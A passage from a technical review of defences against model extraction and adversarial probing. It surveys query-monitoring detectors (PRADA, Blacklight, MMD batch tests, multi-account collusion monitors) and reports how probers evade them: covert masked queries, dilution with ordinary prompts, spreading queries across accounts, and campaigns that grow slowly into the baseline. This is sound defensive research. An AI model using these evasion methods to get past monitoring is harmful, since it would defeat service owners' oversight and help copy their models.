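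*d* ≤ Pr(step length ≤ *RM*/(1 − *f*)).

*R* is the most that the detector stretches any distance, divided by the least. When the steps are much shorter than *M*, the ceiling is close to 100% and rules out very little. It becomes restrictive when honest queries lie close together, because *M* is then small. Photographs taken by different people seldom match closely, but an insurer may quote for hundreds of drivers of the same age with the same car in the same town. An honest customer who changes the excess on a quote also produces two nearly identical queries within a minute. The trade-off is therefore likely to be worse for insurers than for image services.

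Hooda and colleagues tested two such detectors on a million pictures sampled from each of two collections. Catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and this trade-off got worse as the attacker's steps grew. Larger steps also gave the attacker a poorer estimate of which small change would fool the model. A prober looking for an income cutoff by repeated halving doesn't have this problem, because the search needs no such estimate and begins with its largest steps.

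### Queries that an observer cannot interpret

Cryptographers have also studied whether probing can be hidden from someone who reads every query and answer. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) begins with a biologist whose experiments are public but who wants to be the only person to learn from them. The paper calls a learning method covert if an observer learns nothing beyond what random examples would have taught. To prove that a method is covert, the paper shows that a simulator with access only to random examples can produce a record of queries and answers that no efficient program can distinguish from the real one. An efficient program is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

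Covert learning is useful only for functions that are hard to learn from random examples and easy to learn from chosen ones. *Lecture 19* (Ozer and Yun, 2026), notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, describes a standard case called learning parity with noise (LPN). The function has *n* yes-or-no inputs, and its answer depends on whether an odd or even number of the inputs in a secret subset are "yes". A small share of its answers are wrong. The fastest known way to find the subset from random examples takes time that grows almost exponentially with *n*. A learner who can choose queries can instead test each input by sending a random query, then sending it again with only that input changed. If the answers usually differ over several such pairs, the input is in the subset. The total number of queries is roughly proportional to *n*.

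A monitor could easily spot those pairs. Canetti and Karchmer hide them by adding a mask to each query. To make a mask, the learner first collects *n* random examples, then combines a secret subset of their inputs and changes a few entries at random. If LPN is hard, an efficient observer can't tell the masked query from random input. The learner knows which examples went into the mask, so she can subtract their effect from the answer.

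They prove that this works for noisy parity functions if LPN is hard when errors are rare. They also prove it for moderately sized decision trees, which classify an applicant through a series of questions. That proof needs a stronger assumption, that LPN is hard even for programs given subexponential time, far more than "efficient" allows. Nobody has proved either assumption, although cryptographers have built public-key encryption on the first.

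A company's query monitor is an observer of this kind. Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) covers any defence that looks for extraction in the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is "complete" if honest clients can use the model freely, and "sound" if it catches adversaries and stops them from copying the model. The main theorem is that, for models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent, no efficient defence that meets a basic form of completeness can also be sound, unless the stronger LPN assumption is false. The masked queries look like an honest client's random inputs, so a defence that lets the honest queries through must let the masked ones through as well.

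Some covert methods need no unproven assumptions about what is hard to compute, but they work only if the observer cannot see part of the learner's activity. Canetti and Karchmer give one for functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. The learner already holds random examples that the observer has never seen, and queries only inputs that differ slightly from them. Without those examples, the queries look random to the observer. *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) spreads the queries over several servers, so the method stays covert unless all the servers share what they see. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) notes that this version also needs no assumptions about what is hard to compute.

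Holmgren and Jawale's result gives firms a practical reason to pool their logs, because it doesn't apply when one monitor receives every query. An insurer may offer the same prices through its website, its call centre and several comparison sites. If each channel monitors only its own queries, none of them has a record of the whole pattern. The result also doesn't cover a shopper who asks ten insurers for a price, since their models are different functions.

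### Verified inputs and paid queries

The covert learning results don't transfer directly to a bank, because most assume that honest inputs are uniformly random. A loan form filled in at random might describe a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Masked queries would look random, so they would stand out from real applications. Karchmer extended the method to inputs that follow other distributions, but only if the inputs are independent of one another and the model depends on very few of them. In real applications, income, age and home ownership are related.

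Small forms also weaken the cryptography. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, the parity problem has 2²⁰ (about a million) possible selections, and an ordinary computer can try them all. The assumption becomes credible only with many more inputs, as in a fraud model that uses hundreds of details about past transactions. Most of those details come from the bank's own records, so a prober could not set them freely.

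A prober may not need to disguise its queries to copy a simple credit model. Covert learning protects the prober's secret only when random examples are not enough to learn from, and a lender typically builds its model from the records of ordinary past applicants. If the lender could learn the model from those records, a prober could probably copy it by submitting enough ordinary-looking applications.

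Identity checks limit how many of those applications the prober can make. Karchmer's theorem doesn't rule out this defence, because it covers only defences that analyse queries. Khilar similarly concludes from the α/π limit that a lasting defence needs some feature that differs between campaigns and honest groups. A verified identity or a record of which quotes lead to a purchase could provide one. The purchase record is weaker evidence, since most comparison shoppers also leave without buying from a given insurer.

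Charging for queries also affects how much the limits on detection matter in practice, because a prober who hides must pay for many queries that teach them little. In Khilar's example, the campaign sends 19,680 queries to obtain about 342 useful ones, so at £1 per query each useful answer would cost about £58. Canetti and Karchmer note that artificial queries can be expensive in laboratory science, where each one may require making an unstable compound, and that a learner might accept a less accurate model to avoid them. A prober faces a similar choice if each loan application incurs a fee or leaves a mark on someone's credit file.

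Online insurance quotes have much less of this protection, because they are usually free and a user can often get one for an invented driver. The insurer could check the driver's details before issuing a policy, but by then the prober has the price.

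## Experiments with detectors that watch one account

An insurer has to judge queries as they arrive if it wants to catch someone probing its model before it gives out the prices. The simplest evidence is the history of a single account. Researchers have been building detectors that use such histories since 2017, and they have tested most of these detectors on images.

Some of these detectors look for model extraction. Others look for attempts to make an adversarial example, an input with changes that a person would hardly notice but that make the model answer wrongly. Finding one usually takes hundreds or thousands of queries, many of them small variations on earlier ones. The closest equivalent in finance is a customer who keeps adjusting an application until the model accepts it.

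### Distances between queries

*PRADA* (2018) presents a detector for model extraction that examines the distances between a user's queries. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, and those between an ordinary user's queries should too. An attacker who makes new queries by changing old ones by a fixed amount produces the same few distances repeatedly, which show up as spikes in the distribution.

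For each account, PRADA stores a selection of past queries, grouped by the answer the model gave. When a new query arrives, PRADA finds the closest stored query with the same answer and records the distance between them. It stores the new query only if this distance is large enough, which limits the memory it needs. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and applies the Shapiro-Wilk test to the rest. The test gives a number *W* between 0 and 1, which is near 1 if the distances fit a normal distribution. PRADA raises an alarm if *W* falls below a threshold *δ*.

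The experiments used two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for road signs. Thirty simulated honest users each sent 6,000 pictures, and the false-alarm rate was the share of 50-query blocks with at least one alarm. On the digits, PRADA gave no false alarms at a threshold of 0.96 and detected all three attacks. It detected two after 120 and 130 queries, soon after the attackers switched from their 100 ordinary pictures to artificial ones, and the third after 5,560 queries. On the road signs, a threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. A threshold of 0.94 detected all four and gave false alarms in 0.1% of blocks, excluding honest users who sent series of similar photographs.

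After an alarm, the owner could block the account or return a wrong answer, such as the model's second choice. But by then the attacker may have learned a lot. *PRADA* estimates that the best attack on the digits had an 83% agreement score when the detector caught it, compared with 98% after 102,400 queries. The attacker had learned most of this from the ordinary pictures at the start, which did not look unusual.

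PRADA would be too slow to catch someone copying a simple credit model. A prober can copy a 20-input scorecard from 21 raw scores, long before PRADA has enough distances to run its first test. PRADA is better suited to larger models. Researchers retested it on language-model traffic in 2026.

### Counting near neighbours

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector built to catch people searching for adversarial examples. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each picture into 256 numbers. It is trained to give similar numbers to different versions of the same picture, such as a rotated or brightened copy. The detector is "stateful" because it stores these numbers for each account's earlier queries. It calculates the average distance from each new query to the 50 nearest earlier ones, and if the average falls below a threshold,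 the service cancels the account.

Chen and colleagues chose a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, setting the threshold so that this share of their training pictures would trigger an alarm if someone sent them all in random order. The rate assumes that honest users send unrelated pictures. It also applies to each query, so if errors were independent, a broker who sent 1,000 queries would have a 63% chance of losing the account. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

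They tested two standard attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, but one set off 288 alarms on average and the other 6,377. If the attacker lost an account with each alarm, a single adversarial example would require hundreds or thousands of accounts.

Both attacks triggered about one alarm for every 51 queries, because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. An attacker can therefore make about 50 queries from each new account without raising an alarm. That hardly helps someone who needs 14,000, but it is more than enough to find an income cutoff or copy a simple scorecard.

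Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. Chen and colleagues calculated that 10.8 million encoded queries from one extremely heavy user would take up 5.5 gigabytes and cost about 14 US cents a month to keep.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed in *Blacklight* that attackers could easily replace a cancelled account, so their detector, also called Blacklight, compares each query with recent queries from all users. To do this quickly, it reduces each picture to a short fingerprint. It rounds the pixel values and slides a window 20 or 50 values wide along them. A hash function turns the contents of each window into a number that is practically impossible to reverse, and Blacklight keeps 50 of these numbers as the fingerprint. A slightly altered picture has mostly the same values after rounding, so its fingerprint is mostly the same.

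If more than 25 of the 50 numbers match those of an earlier query, Blacklight rejects the new query but leaves the account open. An honest user who triggers a false alarm therefore loses only one answer.

In tests with five attacks on four collections of pictures, Blacklight detected every attack. It usually detected them after two to seven queries, but took 19 to 48 on average for the Boundary attack, a slow method. It flagged 62% to 95% of the queries in that attack and at least 95% in the others. When it rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of the harmless test pictures.

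Li, Shan and colleagues also tested the earlier detector on CIFAR-10. It flagged only 1% to 2% of attack queries because it raises an alarm once every 51 queries. Attackers who continued after each alarm succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. This comparison assumes that replacing a cancelled account costs nothing, so it understates how well cancelling accounts would work at a bank that verifies its customers.

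Comparing queries from all users also creates a problem for insurers, because different customers often need almost identical quotes. Blacklight could mistake the second of two similar drivers for an attacker, an example of the trade-off Hooda and colleagues proved.

### Queries close to the boundary

Boundary detection counts how many of an account's queries fall close to the decision boundary, where an image classifier gives its top two answers nearly equal probabilities. It flags accounts that send many such images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) credits the method to a 2022 proposal by Xiu-Chuan Li and three co-authors. Lee and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates for it.

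A lender could use the same method even if it tells applicants only "approve" or "decline", because it can see how close each score is to the cutoff. But in the six-step search described earlier for an income cutoff of £41,500, only the third, fifth and sixth applications, at £40,000, £42,000 and £41,000, were within £2,000 of the cutoff, so the search ends with the account's third suspicious query. Lee and colleagues make the same criticism, that an attacker whose queries are near the boundary is probably close to success.

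*Fraternal Twins* (2017) had already proposed something similar for decision trees, which suit tables of applicant data better than picture classifiers do. The idea came from digital watermarking, where owners hide marks in pictures and attackers use repeated queries to learn how to remove them. The detector places a margin around each boundary in the tree, with a width that depends on where the training data lie. It then looks for accounts that send an unusual number of queries inside the margin.

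Being near a model's decision boundary is weak evidence of bad intent. *ADDMU* (2022) found that two leading detectors of adversarial text mostly recognised inputs near the boundary, whether or not they were hostile. On hostile inputs further away, the detectors did worse than random guessing. A boundary detector would also flag a lender's borderline applicants. Someone who narrowly misses a loan has good reason to check the figures and apply again, which adds another query to the count.

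Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, tried to measure how much of a model each user could have learned. They designed two measures for decision trees. For the more thorough one, the monitor trains its own tree on a user's queries and the answers to them. It then measures the tree's information gain, which is how much the tree reduces uncertainty about the right answers for a set of test cases. The user's extraction status is

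100 × (information gain of the user's tree) / (information gain of the owner's tree),

and the monitor warns the owner when this passes a chosen threshold.

The simpler measure stores only the lowest and highest values the user has tried in each region of the tree, then calculates how much of the region lies between them. Suppose the income model covers £0 to £64,000. The prober's declined applications run from £32,000 to £41,000, which is 22% of the declined range. The approved ones run from £42,000 to £48,000, or 27% of the approved range. By the simpler measure, the prober would have learned about a quarter of the model, even though they know the cutoff to within £1,000. A tree trained on the same six answers would place its cutoff between £41,000 and £42,000, so the thorough measure would correctly give a result close to 100%.

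The measure that needs less computation also can't handle categories such as job titles. *PRADA* objects more broadly that nobody had measured the false-alarm rate and that an honest user might explore just as much of the model as an attacker. An insurance broker with thousands of clients would soon set off the warning. It would correctly show how much the broker could have learned, but not that the broker planned to copy the model.

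### Honest users who repeat themselves

A detector based on similarity works only if honest users rarely send nearly the same query twice. *PRADA* tested an exception, a self-driving car that photographs a road sign repeatedly as it approaches. The test used 207 series of 30 photographs. The photographs were very similar within a series and much further apart between series, so the distances did not fit a normal distribution. At the threshold of 0.94, which caught all four attacks, these honest series set off many false alarms. *PRADA* acknowledges that the detector may not be reliable in every setting.

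Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on Blacklight in 2026. They made 100 sequences of each of four kinds, each with 50 queries, and counted how many Blacklight flagged. The table gives the count for CIFAR-10 first, then for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

| Type of sequence | Blacklight, original settings | Blacklight, adjusted settings | Detector using timing |
|---|---|---|---|
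| Attacks | 100, 100 | 53, 41 | 100, 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 0, 18 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| One picture with random noise added | 97, 76 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Camera stills | 100, 96 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With its original settings, Blacklight flagged nearly all the sequences of camera stills, because consecutive frames from a fixed camera are almost identical. Adjusting the settings removed the false alarms but let about half the attacks through.

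The last column shows the detector that Lee and colleagues designed to avoid this problem. It collects runs of at least 15 similar queries, using fingerprints like Blacklight's. It then uses the soft labels, which are the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer, to track the probability of the model's first answer through the rest of the run. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier results, so this probability tends to drift over time. With stills from a fixed camera, it should vary at random. The Ljung-Box test, a standard statistical check, measures how strongly the values depend on earlier ones, and the detector flags the run if the test's *p*-value is below 0.025.

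This detector caught all 200 attacks in the table and flagged none of the 600 honest sequences. Lee and colleagues also tried it on attacks hidden among thousands of honest pictures. It detected these attacks after about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. They report an average false-positive rate of 6% on ImageNet, compared with 42% for Blacklight. The paper defines this rate in one place as the share of honest queries flagged and in another as the share of flags that were wrong, so the 6% is hard to compare with results from other studies.

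Timing may be less useful in insurance. Comparison shoppers also respond to earlier answers when they raise the excess step by step to see how far the premium falls, so the price drifts steadily. The car approaching a road sign could cause the same difficulty, because the model should become more certain as the sign gets larger. The honest sequences in this experiment came from surveillance cameras, which don't move towards what they film.

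*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tried to recognise attacks by the structure of a whole sequence of queries. Its system links each new query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough, and the linked queries form groups. Each group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links, so large, closely connected groups score highest. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high scores.

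A neural network then examines the structure of each suspicious group that has more than 15 queries. An attacker typically sends many variations of one picture, moves to a better starting point and repeats, which produces a branching pattern. Queries from honest users tend to form small, scattered clusters. The system refuses queries in any group it identifies as an attack.

In tests with six attacks on four collections of pictures, where 1% of the queries were hostile, the system flagged 96% of the hostile queries and 0.04% of the honest ones. Blacklight flagged 71% and 0.77%. The newer system needed 20 queries on average to detect an attack, compared with five for Blacklight. Its advantage was much larger when honest queries resembled one another. It flagged 0.23% of the frames from 100 videos of people's faces, while Blacklight flagged 31.68%. Much of the improvement came from the neural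 network. In tests with one of the attacks, removing it raised the false-alarm rate from zero to 5.3%.

Attackers who adapted to the early detectors defeated many of them. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, their average success rate was 78% against Blacklight and 4% against the newer system.

Real traffic would probably contain a much smaller share of hostile queries than these tests did. If one query in 10,000 were hostile and the other rates stayed the same, about 19% of the newer system's flags would be right. If the honest queries were as repetitive as the video frames, only 4% would be.

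### What "similar" would mean for a loan application

A lender that wanted to use any of the similarity detectors would first have to decide how to measure the distance between two applications. Chen and colleagues leave this question to future work, suggesting that each field would need its own encoder. Pixels are all measured on the same scale, but a loan application combines pounds, years and job titles. If the lender used the raw numbers, a £1 difference in income would count as much as a one-year difference in time at an address. Dividing each number by its usual spread would fix this, but the lender would still need a way to measure the distance between job titles, such as nurse and teacher.

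The image encoder learned from altered copies of pictures that still showed the same thing. A slightly brighter photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so if the model changes its answer, it has made a mistake. But a slightly higher income can be a good reason to approve a loan, so a model that gives two similar applications different results may be working correctly. The lender needs to know whether the new income is true, which it can't determine from the query history.

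The distance between two applications is a poor way to tell a prober from a customer correcting a typing error. A customer who enters £25,000 instead of £52,000 and then fixes it changes the income by £27,000, more than the largest step (£16,000) in the prober's search for the income cutoff. A customer who corrects £41,050 to £41,500 changes it by only £450, less than the prober's smallest step of £1,000. Counting the fields that changed doesn't help either, because the customer and the prober both change only the income.

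The number of similar applications is more informative. Correcting an error produces two, while the search for the cutoff produces six. A detector like Blacklight, which reacts to a single match, could refuse the corrected application. The detectors that require 15 or 50 similar queries would miss the search. A lender could set the limit at four or five, but would then also flag applicants who try several loan amounts to find one they can afford.

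## Experiments with detectors that compare many accounts

A detector that examines each account separately is of little use against a prober who spreads queries across many accounts. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FlowGuard* with 200 attack queries to an image classifier. The PRADA detector flagged 83% to 84% of the queries when one account sent them all, but none when 100 accounts sent two each, because no account had enough queries for its statistical test. The experiment used small photographs and ran each condition once, but the result follows from PRADA's design.

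Schwarzer and colleagues propose a detector, also called FlowGuard, that ignores which account sent a query. It learns how probable different pictures are in ordinary traffic and rejects any that are too improbable. It caught 97% of the queries in one attack and 100% in another, regardless of how many accounts sent them, but it also rejected 17% of legitimate pictures. Both attacks generated their pictures from scratch, and realistic queries would be much harder for such a filter to detect.

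To catch realistic queries spread across many accounts, a detector has to analyze the accounts together. *FDINet* (2023), an early attempt, measures how far each query departs from the features of a model's normal inputs, then checks whether several clients' queries depart in similar ways. In the tests by Schwarzer and colleagues, it flagged 53% of honest queries.

### Comparing a batch of traffic with the past

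Liu and colleagues designed a detector that needs only the text of the queries and a record of past honest traffic. It tests whether the mix of queries in a batch of 1,500 differs from the usual mix. The batch can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service.

A sentence encoder first turns each query into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The detector then compares the new batch *X* with a batch *Y* of past honest queries, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

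MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) + mean *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × mean *k*(*x*, *y*).

Here *k* is the similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The statistic adds the average similarity within the new batch to the average similarity within the past batch, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two batches.

Suppose pairs of ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.3. For a batch of ordinary queries, all three averages are about 0.3, so the score is about 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. An attacker's queries might all concern one subject, with an average similarity of 0.5 to each other and 0.2 to past traffic. A batch containing only those queries would score 0.5 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

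Mixing in honest queries lowers the score quickly. If a share *ρ* of the batch is hostile, the expected score is *ρ*² times that of a wholly hostile batch. In the example, it would be 0.004 when 10% of the queries are hostile and 0.001 when 5% are.

The detector sets its threshold using only honest data. It compares 1,000 pairs of honest batches and picks the score that 95% of the pairs stay below. A threshold set this way would normally flag 5% of honest batches, but the false-alarm rate in the tests was 0.3% because the detector averages each new batch's score over 20 different honest batches, which removes much of the chance variation. When Liu and colleagues used one comparison batch instead of 20, the rate rose to 5.3%.

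They tested the detector on 14 pairs of attacker and honest queries:

- One pair set medical questions written to copy a model's knowledge against medical questions from real chat users.
- One set reading-comprehension questions wrapped in a template against the same kind of questions without it.
- Four set text selected from Wikipedia against news stories, film reviews or social media posts.
- Eight set random or natural text derived from Wikipedia against the inputs of four language tasks.

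None of the pairs involved finance.

Liu and colleagues also adapted PRADA and five other older methods to the same batches and embeddings. SEAT counts pairs of very similar queries. CAP measures how widely the queries spread. The Mahalanobis method measures the queries' distance from the centre of honest traffic, while pseudo-energy uses their distances from clusters within that traffic. DATE uses a language model trained on honest text to score how odd each query is. The table gives the share of batches that each method flagged, averaged over the 14 pairs.

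| Method | Honest batches | 5% hostile | 10% hostile | 25% hostile | All hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Pseudo-energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 95.4% |
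| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis method caught more of the batches that were 5% hostile than MMD did, but it also flagged nearly 50 times as many honest batches. A service that handles a million queries a day would fill about 667 batches a day. At these rates, MMD would raise about two false alarms a day and the Mahalanobis method about 95.

The older methods did even worse without the adaptations. The original PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users' query streams and 49.0% of attackers', so its alarms did not help distinguish the two groups. Its assumption about the distances between honest queries held for unrelated pictures but evidently fails for text.

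MMD averaged 59%, but its results varied widely between pairs. It caught every 5% hostile batch in two of the pairs, but only 4% of them in two others, where the attacker sent Wikipedia text to a model that answers questions about short passages. Batch size also matters. In a test on five of the pairs, MMD caught 74.4% of 5% hostile batches when they held 1,500 queries, but 1.2% when they held 100.

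Twenty-one queries are enough to copy a 20-input scorecard. They would make up 1.4% of a 1,500-query batch, well below the smallest share in these tests.

### Looking for accounts that move together

Liu and colleagues set the threshold and measured false alarms on honest batches sampled at random from the same collection, so both sets of batches had the same mix of topics. Real traffic changes from week to week. When Khilar ran the MMD test on real chat logs with a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, the actual rate was 11.6%.

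The logs came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a chatbot. For development, Khilar used about a million messages sent between April 2023 and April 2024. Khilar added a campaign of 50 colluding accounts, which together sent about 1,640 prompts a week from a public collection of maths problems. Each account sent about as many prompts as a typical honest user, so volume did not distinguish it from honest users. Detectors that judged accounts one at a time caught the campaign in at most 1% of weeks.

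Khilar's monitor instead looks for a group of accounts whose queries depart from normal traffic in the same way. It embeds each query and summarises an account's queries as a fingerprint, which records the topics the account keeps returning to. It then adjusts the fingerprint for what all users asked about in the previous four weeks, so that an account doesn't stand out merely for asking about a popular topic. Next, it compares every pair of accounts and picks out the group whose adjusted fingerprints agree most strongly. The group's score is

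*T* = ln *S*(broad) − ln *S*(fine),

where *S* measures how concentrated the group's queries are compared with unrelated ones. The broad version picks up a shared subject, and the fine version picks up near-copies of the same text. Khilar calls this the two-scale test.

The monitor raises an alarm if the score is higher than in nearly all past weeks. It has to use whole weeks, because shuffling accounts or queries to imitate past traffic would break up the honest groups that the threshold needs to allow for. The history also has to be recent. Thresholds that Khilar set once on early weeks later gave false alarms 12% of the time, instead of 1%.

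The two-scale test caught the maths campaign in 79% to 93% of the development weeks, depending on the run. But when Khilar replaced half of each account's prompts with ordinary ones, detection fell to between 21% and 24%.

Dilution works because the monitor gives more weight to accounts that depart further from normal. If *y*(*a*) and *y*(*b*) are the adjusted fingerprints of two accounts, the original version compares them by their product *y*(*a*) · *y*(*b*). Halving the length of both fingerprints cuts this product to a quarter. Khilar's revised version, hollowed selection, compares only their directions:

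*r*(*a*, *b*) = *y*(*a*) · *y*(*b*) / (|*y*(*a*)| |*y*(*b*)|).

Halving the lengths leaves *r* unchanged, so accounts that share an interest in maths still match after each has sent many unrelated prompts. The revised version also ignores each account's similarity to itself, because otherwise one honest user who asked only about chemistry homework could dominate the result.

### A test on 17 unseen weeks

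Khilar had made all these choices while looking at results from the same 24 test weeks, which tends to make a detector look better than it is. So Khilar froze the procedure, wrote down 13 predictions, and then ran the procedure once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. The test also included multi-outlier selection, a version that scores up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score. The table shows how often each version raised an alarm.

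| Traffic added to the week | Two-scale | Hollowed | Multi-outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Maths campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Maths campaign, half ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real users' prompts, weighted towards maths | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Honest benchmark from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Honest benchmark from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

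The plain campaign was as easy to catch as before, and the false-alarm rate was about twice the intended 1%. Only hollowed selection still caught the diluted campaign. Its detection rate was 50% to 57% across three versions of the campaign, and rose to 96% when the monitor examined every account active that week instead of a sample. Seventeen weeks are too few to measure a false-alarm rate near 1% precisely. Even a detector with no false alarms in 24 weeks could have a true rate of up to about 12%.

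In the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts that the two-scale test flagged were colluding, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. An alarm therefore gives investigators a place to start, and other evidence can help them find the rest. When Khilar supplied 30% of the colluding accounts, as if payment records had already linked them, a search for similar accounts raised the total share found to between 96% and 100%. The search had an advantage because it used the actual number of accounts in the campaign.

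### How much the undetected campaigns learned

A prober who avoids detection gains little if they learn nothing from the disguised queries. To measure how useful the queries would be, Khilar trained a small language model, the student, on the prompts and answers that each campaign would have collected. The student had 360 million parameters and solved 3.5% of a set of school maths problems before this training.

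After 3,000 queries from the plain campaign, the student's score rose by 10.4 percentage points. The diluted campaign added 7.6 points, because half its queries taught the student nothing about maths. No detector caught a campaign made of real users' prompts, weighted towards maths, but it added only 2.2 points. The most successful undetected campaign used maths problems that another model had rewritten to sound like real users. It added 4.4 points, or 42% of the plain campaign's gain.

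The limiting factor was the supply of convincing prompts. A classifier labeled only 7.9% of the rewritten problems as genuine messages. A more capable model might do much better, since the one that rewrote them was small. The 42% figure is also uncertain, because the test had only 400 problems and 4.4 points is about 18 of them.

Disguising the queries also harms the student's performance much less if the student already has most of the skill. A different small model gained 9.8 points from 100 maths queries and nothing more from 900, and diluting the queries did not measurably harm its performance. Probing a credit model may be closer to this case, because ordinary applications already reveal a lot about a simple scorecard.

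### Rare colluders and gradual change

In Khilar's main tests, colluders made up 14% to 50% of accounts. When they made up 2.5% or less, no detector had both a usable false-alarm rate and a useful detection rate. In the earlier insurer example, probers made up only 0.01% of accounts.

To study larger populations, Khilar pooled accounts from different weeks and kept the campaign at 50 accounts. Khilar set the threshold with hindsight to give exactly 1% false alarms, which a real firm couldn't do. Even so, the two-scale test's detection rate fell from 100% among 250 accounts to 42% among 2,500 and zero among 10,000. When Khilar scored the true group of colluding accounts, it still passed the threshold at every population size, so the monitor was failing to find the right accounts.

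Multi-outlier selection largely solved this problem by examining more groups. With thresholds set in hindsight, it caught 93% to 100% of the undiluted campaigns among up to 10,000 accounts. But with thresholds that a firm could set from past data, its false-alarm rate was at least 5%.

Both the MMD test and Khilar's monitor use recent traffic as their baseline, so a campaign that grows slowly can become part of that baseline. In the unseen weeks, Khilar let a campaign build up over the eight weeks before the test. Hollowed selection then caught it 32% of the time, compared with 98% when it began suddenly, and multi-outlier selection's detection rate fell from 89% to zero. A long history doesn't prevent this, because if the threshold is the score that 99% of past periods stay below, the campaign needs to affect only slightly more than 1% of those periods to set the threshold.

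Liu and colleagues found the same weakness by adding attack queries to the record of honest traffic. When attack queries made up 1% of the record, MMD's detection rate for batches with 5% attack queries fell from 60% to 31%. When they made up 5% of the record, MMD flagged 63% of honest batches and only 0.3% of batches with 5% attack queries. It treated some attack traffic as normal, so batches without any looked unusual.

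A firm can keep an old, trusted record alongside the recent one. In Khilar's development weeks, this raised detection of the slow campaign from 12% to 44%, but the false-alarm rate was 5.2%. An old record also goes out of date. A bank's applications change when interest rates move or when a comparison site starts promoting its loans, and both changes would look like attacks when compared with the old record.

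### Honest benchmarks

A company choosing between chatbots might give each one a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions, spread over several accounts. Khilar simulated this with a set of maths problems. The two-scale test flagged these honest groups of accounts in 79% to 80% of the development weeks, about as often as it flagged the campaign. In the unseen weeks, hollowed selection flagged every benchmark that used ten accounts.

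The two-scale test reacted to any group that concentrated on a topic most users seldom raise. Benchmarks that covered many subjects, by contrast, caused alarms in only 2% to 7% of weeks. Khilar had expected the test to recognise data made for training, which covers a topic evenly and avoids near-copies. But repeating the same questions barely reduced detection, and the test caught problems written by people more often than generated ones.

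An auditor testing a lender's model for age discrimination might use several accounts to send hundreds of applications that differ mainly in age. A monitor that compares accounts would probably flag the auditor. Khilar recommends that a person review each alarm before the firm acts on it.

### Slowing accounts at random

A firm can get stronger evidence by changing how it treats some accounts, such as by slowing one group. If that group's work then moves to other accounts, the two groups are probably connected. But the other accounts might have become busier anyway, for example because of a deadline. Khilar proposes slowing the group at random times, so that outside events can match the schedule only by chance.

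In the simulation, the monitor flags a group and chooses 50 similar accounts to watch. Each week for 12 weeks, it decides at random whether to slow the flagged group, with at least one slowed week and at least one normal week. That leaves 2¹² − 2 = 4,094 possible schedules. At the end, it measures how much the watched accounts' relevant traffic increased when the flagged group was slowed, allowing for a delay of up to a week.

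It then calculates what the same traffic would have given under each of the other schedules. Suppose only 40 of the 4,094 give a difference at least as large as the observed one. A result this strong would occur about 1% of the time if the two groups were unconnected. The calculation doesn't depend on past traffic, so a campaign can't corrupt the threshold by growing slowly.

In the simulation, with false alarms limited to 1%, the test raised one false alarm in 120 runs where the accounts were unconnected. When the flagged group held about half of a campaign, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to other accounts. Campaigns that didn't move their work lost 40% of their traffic.

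But honest teams also move their work when an account slows down. Khilar simulated a team of 20 accounts that shared a list of tasks, with half the accounts in the flagged group. The test detected a connection in 82% to 98% of runs. The accounts were indeed connected, but the team had done nothing wrong.

The test also harms honest users. Khilar estimates that each detection would involve slowing about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts in roughly six of 12 weeks. An insurance broker whose quotes arrived late for six weeks would lose customers to competitors.

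### Linking accounts by timing

The timing of requests can also show that accounts are connected. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studied cases where a few programs share many accounts. Each program sends a request, waits for the answer and then sends another, often from a different account. If eight programs share 40 accounts, at most eight accounts are busy at once. When one becomes idle, another soon becomes busy, so the number of busy accounts hardly changes.

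The occupancy ratio measures this. It divides the variance of the total number of requests in progress by the sum of the variances for each account:

*R* = Var(*N*) / Σ Var(*Xᵢ*).

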